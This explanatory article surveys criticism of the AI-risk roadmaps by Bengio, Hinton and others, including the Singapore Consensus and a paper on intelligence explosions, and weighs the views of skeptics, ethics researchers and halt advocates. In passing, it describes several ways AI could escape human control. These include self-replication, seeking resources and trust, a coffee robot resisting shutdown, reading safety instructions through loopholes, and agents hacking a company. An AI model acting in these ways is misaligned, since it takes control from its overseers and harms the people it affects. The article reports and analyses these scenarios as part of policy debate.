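# Criticism of scientists' consensus roadmaps on AI risk: skeptics, AI ethics researchers and halt advocates

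## What the roadmaps say and who objects

Since 2023, groups of prominent scientists have published *roadmaps*, joint plans that set out research or policy steps for managing extreme risks from artificial intelligence. These are risks of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, up to extinction. The main roadmaps are a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, the Singapore Consensus of 2025 with its 2026 update, and a September 2026 paper on AI systems that do AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, co-wrote both papers.

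The critics have little in common. Skeptics think the extreme risks are unlikely, distant or poorly supported by evidence. AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that AI systems and their makers cause now, object that the roadmaps neglect it. Halt advocates also fear extreme risks but think the proposed remedies are far too weak. Much of their criticism was a response to open letters or company announcements, and whether it also applies to the roadmaps depends on their contents.

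### What the roadmaps ask for

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, begin with the race among companies to build "generalist" AI systems that match or exceed people in most cognitive work. The 25 authors give no date but ask readers to take seriously the possibility that such systems arrive in this decade or the next. They fear much familiar harm on a larger scale, such as injustice, crime, surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare. They also fear a less familiar harm, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

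The authors argue that people could lose control of an AI system because training can give it goals that nobody chose. Developers train the system with a reward signal, in effect a score for good behaviour, but the score usually fails to capture everything they intend, and the training data never cover every situation. A capable enough system might then pursue its goals by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself to other servers, as computer worms do. People can also lose control without any scheming by AI systems. Once these systems work faster and more cheaply than people, a company or an army that still pays humans to check every AI decision may lose to a rival that has stopped doing so. The authors think research could reduce these risks, but concede that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problem in time.

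They estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety, and they call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their research list covers both. It includes ways to reduce bias and to integrate the values of the many populations that AI will affect, as well as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also includes resilience, which in the wider debate means society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

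Bengio and colleagues want governments to gain insight into frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They say regulators should protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, keep a register of frontier systems and monitor the use of supercomputers. Regulators should also ensure that outside auditors can access a model's inner workings from the start of its development.

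Bengio and colleagues would also shift the burden of proof to developers. Current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one, so a regulator who had to prove danger would often miss it. They want the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risks stay within set limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Government would set the limits, employ experts to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims prove false. Bengio and colleagues see a political advantage in this approach because a weak system is easier to show safe, so people who expect AI progress to stall can accept the rule and expect it to be easy to meet. For the same reason, they favour requirements that tighten automatically when AI systems reach certain capability milestones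 and relax if progress slows.

Until such laws exist, companies should publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific safety measure if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a layperson through making a pathogen, it will withhold the model until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards.

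The strongest language concerns future systems that might escape human control. Governments "must be prepared to" license the development of such systems, limit their autonomy in important social roles, and halt their development and release if they show worrying capabilities. The authors want governments to acquire these powers now but to use them depending on what the systems turn out to be able to do, and they do not ask companies to stop work in 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published an earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023, so any criticism from before May 2024 can only refer to that version, if it refers to a roadmap at all.

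The Singapore Consensus is almost entirely about research. Singapore hosted meetings of scientists, companies and officials in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a report. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and call the result "not a policy document". They sort the research into four areas. Risk assessment covers measuring what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development covers building a system that does what its designers specified, and checking that it does. Control covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. Societal resilience became a separate area only in 2026. A companion report adds ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. One principle is to give an agent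 no more access than its task needs.

The priorities are broader than the phrase "extreme risk" suggests. Casper and Mindermann list biological weapons and loss of control, along with sexual abuse imagery, chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, and agents that outsiders hijack through hidden instructions. They give particular attention to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. By their figures, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They also worry about oversight inside AI companies, where AI systems now help supervise other AI systems and some models can detect when someone is testing them.

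None of this obliges a company to do anything. Casper and Mindermann themselves acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also addresses policy, but on the narrower subject of an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advance into months or less. Seven of the paper's 22 authors had also worked on the *Science* paper, and a few work for frontier developers. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy.

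They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, in effect enlarging the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that take over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems under only high-level human supervision completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today. The authors estimate that a single developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of millions of researchers once AI systems reach expert level at a running cost like today's.

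Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a single number, *r*, the "returns to research effort", for the case in which AI systems already do all the research:

- If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays the same.
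- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

They cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They acknowledge that both conditions are major assumptions. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on whether slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would limit the loop's speed.

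If it did take off, they expect that dangers would arrive faster than society could adapt, human oversight of AI research would weaken, and checks on power within and between states would erode. Their policy proposals fall under three priorities.

To make their work more visible, companies would report standard indicators to governments and auditors, such as the share of research contributions made by AI systems and how spending is split between people and computing power. Independent auditors or supervisors might work inside certain companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

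To steer and constrain AI, governments could attach conditions to further development, prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres, and fund tools for verifying international agreements on the pace of progress.

*Adaptation* means preparing emergency plans for loss of control, labour-market shocks or geopolitical instability. It also means improving medical countermeasures and helping citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

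Nearly all of these proposals use the words "should consider". The authors also warn of abuse, for example by a government that slows research at every company except a favourite. Secondhand accounts may give a firmer impression. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research institute where Chan works, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the things policymakers should urgently prioritise. In the paper itself, limits on how far capabilities can rise in a given period are one example of a condition that governments might set, alongside safety measures and broader consultation. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that according to the authors self-improving AI "will create" such an explosion. The authors wrote "could", and Olson adds further down that they call the explosion far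 from certain.

### Reviews, letters and company statements

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is an evidence review, not a roadmap. It summarises research on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what might help. Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its expert advisory panel. It "stops short of making policy recommendations", according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, and the 2026 edition keeps to the same remit. The report contains no plan for critics to attack, but they can still object to how its writers chose or weighed the studies. Casper and Mindermann present the Singapore Consensus as a complement to this review that adds the research agenda.

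Open letters are much shorter than the roadmaps, and their signatories usually endorse a text that somebody else wrote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave little detail on how to carry out the pause. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but proposed no measures. Bengio signed both texts and Hinton signed only the second, so the names on them only partly match those on the roadmaps.

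A company statement is a safety policy or public warning from a frontier developer, so it involves a commercial interest from the start. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) responds to a warning from Anthropic. It argues that readers should take the warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories. This is a worry about regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Even if the worry is justified for Anthropic's warning, a critic would need a further argument to apply it to the *Science* paper.

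### The critics

Skeptics think the case for extreme risks from AI is weak, and so is any plan that depends on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, because he thinks it rests on undersupported assumptions about growth. He is responding to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom rather than to any roadmap, although the estimates of *r* in the September 2026 paper are also growth assumptions. LeCun, whose name is on neither paper, has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society about as gradually as earlier technologies did. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records no consensus among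 experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. New data may not settle the question, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

AI ethics researchers give priority to harms from AI that are already documented, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They argue mainly that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from these harms, and also that it makes AI systems look responsible for what people and companies decide to build and use. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case against the pause letter in March 2023, more than a year before the *Science* paper appeared. Bengio and colleagues name misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as harms already evident, and they deny that anyone has to choose between dealing with those and preparing for new ones.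 They give this only a sentence or two, which does not show that the plan itself serves both aims.

Halt advocates accept most of what the roadmaps say about the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and the campaign group PauseAI hold that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe. In their view, audits and safety cases only make a lethal project look orderly, and only an enforced international stop would be adequate. The *Science* paper offers them some support, since it says "extreme governance measures" would be needed if ensuring safety remains too difficult.

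Some people from the critical camps have also contributed to these documents. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Sophie Toura of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Each contributed in an individual capacity, so their participation is little evidence of what their organisations think of the document.

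### Three tests for an objection

An objection to a roadmap has to pass three tests before it counts against the document:

1. **Does it address what the document says?** "They want to shut AI development down" is roughly fair to the pause letter, at least for six months. Against the *Science* paper it fails, because the authors ask for a power to halt and leave its use to later evidence.
2. **Do its premises have evidence?** The claim that extreme-risk research takes money from work on present harms is a claim about budgets and attention, which someone can check. So is the claim that a rule favours large companies. That a company would like a rule is a reason to look harder, but does not show that the rule is bad.
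3. **Does it survive the best reply?** The best reply may come from the authors or from anyone else. Sometimes they have not made one, and then the fair course is to work out what the text allows them to say.

The accuracy of a criticism can depend on the document. The objection that there is no enforcement is true of the Singapore Consensus, which was never meant as policy. It is false of the *Science* paper, which includes liability and licensing. It is partly true of the September 2026 paper, which discusses mandatory reporting and conditions on development but mostly asks governments only to consider them.

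## Are the risks too speculative to plan for?

Skeptics object that governments should not make policy for a catastrophe that may be impossible and that nobody can put odds on. They have made this case in pieces, mostly in interviews and blog posts. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Present methods, above all large language models, will not produce superhuman systems.
2. Greater intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
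3. Policy needs evidence, and for extreme risks the evidence does not exist.
4. Experts disagree about the danger, so "consensus" is the wrong word for the authors' plans.

LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and founded the start-up AMI Labs, makes the fullest case about capability and motivation. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in his interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is closer to the roadmap authors. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses one scenario, extinction by 2030, but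 says that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

All three were reacting to warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and to Jacob Coxon, not to a roadmap. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that people there and at OpenAI believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The *Science* paper by Bengio and his co-authors contains no such date, so an argument that works against Coxon may not work against the paper.

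### The limits of language models

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text. LeCun thinks this works for material that is already a string of symbols, and he grants that the models are strong in code, mathematics and law. He thinks it fails for the physical world, which is continuous and noisy. He supported this with a calculation at a summit in India in February 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The public text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, so he concludes that text alone cannot be enough. But the calculation compares only the number of bytes, and a byte from a physics textbook may teach more than a byte of video of a wall.

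The Taiwanese news report *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* (鉅亨網) covers another interview, in which LeCun describes two defects in language models that he thinks cannot be patched. He says a language model cannot simulate what an action will do, so it can only reproduce how people talk about consequences. He also says it cannot plan by searching through possible actions, because its written reasoning is a search for words that sound like a good plan. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun wants to build "world models" that learn to predict how a situation will change. He expects everyone to see the need for a new approach by early 2027, but does not promise that anyone will have one by then.

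Test results from 2026 do not suggest that the current approach has stopped improving. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on a set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

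METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths beyond that. In March it also corrected an error that had inflated some recent estimates by up to a fifth.

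Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On the hardest tier, the best model solved about 5% in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between those dates after 42% of all FrontierMath problems were found to contain errors. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without levelling off or accelerating sharply.

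LeCun can accept most of this. FrontierMath tests mathematics and METR's tasks are largely software, and he has already conceded both fields. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to dismiss, because a system has to act, observe the results and plan its next move in an unfamiliar environment. But these environments are small and rule-bound, unlike a kitchen or a road. LeCun often points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do, and none of these benchmarks tests for that. Developers also no longer train frontier models on text alone. They train them on images too, and reward them for finishing tasks. So his claim about text-only training could be correct but have little bearing on the models that companies now build.

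Even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence across the board, it does not follow that the risks are too speculative to plan for. In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long these will take to develop, but they do not say that language models will be the systems to develop them. LeCun is trying to build the missing parts at AMI Labs, and he describes human-level AI as years away but possible. If AMI Labs succeeds, the paper applies to its systems too.

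Some of the danger may also come well before general intelligence. In July 2024 Bengio, writing for himself rather than for all 25 authors, replied to thirteen arguments for not worrying in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that AI systems need not match every human ability to become dangerous, since matching the best people at AI research would be enough to start the feedback loop that the September 2026 paper describes. The automated researchers could then work on whatever abilities were still missing, including robotics. AI research is done with code, mathematics and computer experiments, the areas where LeCun thinks language models do best. It is less clear whether the models can also choose good research questions. The next section, on how fast AI changes the world outside the laboratory, covers tests of AI agents as researchers.

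The computer scientist Cal Newport writes that AI can do great harm without being superintelligent, because an unpredictable model with powerful digital tools can do plenty of damage.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them a survival instinct and a desire for status. AI systems did not evolve, they argued, so they have neither. LeCun has added that even among humans, the smartest are not usually in charge. In a similar argument that appears in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker said that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself".

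Pinker is probably right that goals are separate from intelligence, but this is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' argument. They argue that an AI system would seek control because control is useful for whatever else it is trying to do. Stuart Russell, one of the 25 authors, has long used the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Pinker's point even supports the case for concern a little, because it implies that a very intelligent system will not acquire decent goals just by being intelligent.

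Bengio's essay describes how this could happen to a well-intentioned developer. The developer gives the system a main goal, *G*, and a set of safety instructions, *S*, in ordinary language. If *G* is easy to reach without violating any reading of *S*, all goes well. If the two conflict, the system has to look for a way to satisfy both, as a company's lawyers look for a way to make money within the letter of the law. A strong enough search will tend to find a reading of *S* that its writers never intended. Governments patch laws when companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch instructions for a system smarter than they are.

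He also describes a cruder route, in which someone deliberately gives an AI system the goal of preserving itself, perhaps because they believe machines should succeed humanity. The argument from evolution does not address this case, because a person supplies the drive. He still had this worry in May 2026, when *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

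Selection might also produce unintended selfish drives if AI systems copied themselves with small variations and the copies that spread best survived. Academics disagree about how likely that is. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. Boudry responds to them in *What Does AI Want?*, and his short answer to the title question is "nothing much". He and the philosopher Simon Friederich are more optimistic about the risk.

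LeCun's reply that engineers can design the problem away is better than his reply about evolution. In the systems he proposes, a world model would simulate the results of each possible action, and the system would discard every plan that broke a safety constraint and choose the best remaining plan. In the interview that 鉅亨網 covered, he admits that developers could write the wrong objective or that the world model could predict badly. But he expects people to be able to find and fix such mistakes, which he thinks they cannot do with a language model's errors.

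LeCun and Bengio disagree about less than their public quarrels suggest. Both think a badly written objective could make an AI system go wrong. They differ on whether developers would notice in time, which nobody can test on an architecture that does not yet exist at scale. LeCun is, if anything, gloomier than Bengio about the systems companies sell today, since he says language models are inherently unsafe and nobody can make them reliable.

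He nevertheless has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed test environments. Jordan also blames bad engineering. He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go. Both may be right about the cause. But software that follows its instructions and still does something its developers never wanted is an example of the problem described in the *Science* paper. And if good engineering would have prevented the harm, that is a reason to require it, as regulators already do for chemical plants.

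Jordan also criticizes Hinton. By Jordan's account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that the copies can pool what they learn until growth becomes exponential. Jordan finds none of these steps credible, though he does not say in the interview where each one fails. The *Science* paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," relies only on the step about copies. It says that AI systems can communicate at higher bandwidth than people and that developers can replicate them by the millions, but it does not claim any understanding of the brain.

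### Preparing without a forecast

The demand for evidence is harder to answer, because the authors concede much of the critics' point. Nobody has observed a loss of control that threatened a whole society. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says that the arguments for such scenarios "don't really hold water".

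More specific evidence is mixed. According to CityNews, a report published the previous year by RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND's researchers added that this could change if states built AI into the chain of decisions or if AI systems gained unauthorised access. They thought recent progress could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, but they expected humans to plan and carry out any attack. Such findings do not yield a probability of extinction, but they do suggest which safeguards a government should keep.

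Bengio and colleagues argue that preparation has to start before anyone is sure that highly capable systems are coming, because institutions take a long time to build. They base this on the possibility of such systems and do not claim to know the odds. They write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they give no figures in the main text to show when this would be true.

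Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, *r* the share of that risk which a plan would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *C* the full cost of the plan over the same period. Preparing is worth it if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Take a *p* of 1%, an *r* of 10% and an *L* of $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year and far below any ordinary valuation of human extinction. The plan then lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, from 1% to 0.9%. A tenth of a percent of $100 trillion is $100 billion, so the plan is worth having if it costs less than that. With the loss still at $100 trillion, other assumptions give other limits:

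| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Highest cost worth paying (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $500 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $100 billion |
| 1% | 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | 1% | $100 million |

A skeptic can contest every term, but the dispute is usually about the probability, *p*. A French comparison of LeCun and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, *Yann LeCun considère les craintes d'une "IA-pocalypse" ou d'une extinction de l'humanité*, puts LeCun's estimate close to zero and Amodei's between 10 and 25%.

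The authors' argument is weakest on *r*, though. They admit that technical work may fall short, and a plan against a danger that nobody can describe in detail may remove very little of it. *r* could even be negative if a rule meant to reduce the risk left a few companies with more power and less scrutiny, as LeCun suspects it would. A separate section discusses whether the roadmaps serve the leading companies.

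Skeptics also point to harms that don't appear in a budget. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun says some high school students are depressed because of extinction talk, which he calls "extremely destructive". Jordan thinks such talk harms both young people and technological development once it dominates public debate. These harms count toward *C*, but they come mostly from frightening people, which a law that protects whistleblowers or requires incident reports need not do.

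The *Science* paper's most expensive research proposal is to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At the first example's 1% and 10%, this is worth it as long as those budgets total less than $300 billion over the whole period. Some of the money would buy other benefits, such as less biased or more reliable products, which lowers the net cost. A long halt to development could cost far more, so it would need a higher *p* or *r* to be worth it. The formula therefore supports some of the roadmap's measures much more strongly than others. It also gives a reason for the paper's idea of rules that tighten only when AI systems reach certain capabilities, since society then pays the larger costs only once the danger looks more likely.

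Some critics reject the exercise because they think *p* has no meaningful value. The writer at Talking Points Memo complains that employees of AI companies swap extinction estimates without any framework for assigning them, and agrees with Marcus that most of them know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of future science and politics, and that the only numbers available are subjective, such as those from polls of experts. He would not base policy on them alone, but he trusts them to some extent, as one might trust economists' long-range predictions.

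Dividing the cost of a plan by *r* × *L* gives the lowest *p* at which the plan is worth it. For a plan that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, that threshold is 0.1%, so a government has to judge only whether *p* is above or below one in a thousand. That still takes judgement, but a critic who says that nobody can estimate *p* cannot also be confident that it is below the threshold.

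Skeptics also compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance of God's existence, however small, a reason to believe. Likewise, a large enough loss seems to justify any cost. Bengio replies that a 5% chance, the median answer in a December 2023 survey of AI researchers, is nothing like Pascal's tiny probabilities. This will not persuade anyone who distrusts the survey. Capping the loss, as the table does, is a safer reply. With *L* fixed at $100 trillion, an expensive plan is not worth its cost if *p* is small enough, so skeptics can win the argument by showing that *p* is that small.

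Skeptics might also prefer to wait for evidence. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them, studying the crashes and improving the design, and AI developers could do the same. This approach assumes that people will survive the mistakes and can learn from them, which Bengio and colleagues doubt. Even after the evidence comes in, a regulator needs years to hire experts and write rules.

Gary Marcus rejects the frightening forecasts but still wants to prepare. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies plausible and disconcerting. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported that by October 2026 Marcus had come to expect that AI would cause deaths and called self-regulation insufficient.

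### How much the experts agree

The abstract of the *Science* paper calls it a "short consensus paper" but also refers to "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. Both can be true if the 25 authors agree among themselves about what to do. They could not speak for the whole field, and some of its best-known members, including LeCun and Jordan, disagree. The heads of the leading companies are also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, while Amodei thought they would soon rival it.

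Surveys show a similar spread. In the survey behind the 5% median that Bengio cites, half of the respondents answered 5% or less. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined demandingly as AI that is better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of past predictions, expected it in 2047. Those dates are later than many people at the companies expect, but early enough to matter to anyone writing a treaty now. They are forecasts of capability, and are little evidence of whether the result would be a catastrophe.

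For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way. But in sixteen interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. Most researchers at frontier developers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough.

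Each group had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and the more skeptical participants said companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. One academic said colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Either environment could distort judgement, so it would be a mistake to assume that the company researchers' confidence comes from inside knowledge or that the professors' doubt is neutral.

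The study cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found some by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts, which favours people who already take the subject seriously. David Krueger is also among the *Science* paper's 25 authors. The interviews took place before the results of 2026, which may have changed views on both sides.

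The participants agreed more about policy than about the future. They split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. The word "consensus" fits this agreement on policy reasonably well, but it does not fit any claim about how likely a catastrophe is or when superhuman systems will arrive. Skeptics are right to object when someone uses the authors' names to suggest otherwise.

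But disagreement does not reduce the risk to zero. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right and *p* is zero, and a 10% chance that *p* is 10%. Their weighted average would be 1%, the figure in the first calculation.

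## The view of AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not accept a weighted average like that one. Like some other critics, they think nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to calculate it from. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out another way to plan for AI and is the most developed rival to the roadmaps. In it, they argue against a general outlook they call the superintelligence view, not against the *Science* paper or any other roadmap.

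Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both changed society a great deal but did so gradually, through the choices of people and institutions. They expect the same of AI, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, put no probability on it, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

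### Methods, applications and adoption

AI methods, such as large language models, determine what a system can do. Applications are the products that companies build on those methods, and adoption begins when people and organisations start to use them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of a language model, a code editor that runs on it, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades.

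One reason is that mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Developers need real-world use to find such faults, and safety concerns limit how quickly they can get it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not test unsafe cars on public roads at that scale.

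Organisations also have to rearrange themselves. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings, and then their hiring and training, around the production line.

The essay's figures on AI use date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours on it. Two pieces from August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, draw on the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that pace held, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. The consulting firm McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 40% of companies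 with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software shows the same lag. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. These figures fit the essay's argument well so far, but they cannot show that the larger effects are decades away.

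Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Neither figure measures how much they used it. But a hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool while its doctors already type treatment plans into a chatbot. The group thinks that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most careful ones.

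### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their case does not depend on LeCun's doubts about language models. They deny that capability has to bring power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. On their account, a loss of control takes two steps. A capable system first gains power, then uses it against people. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, works on the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by limiting what any system can reach.

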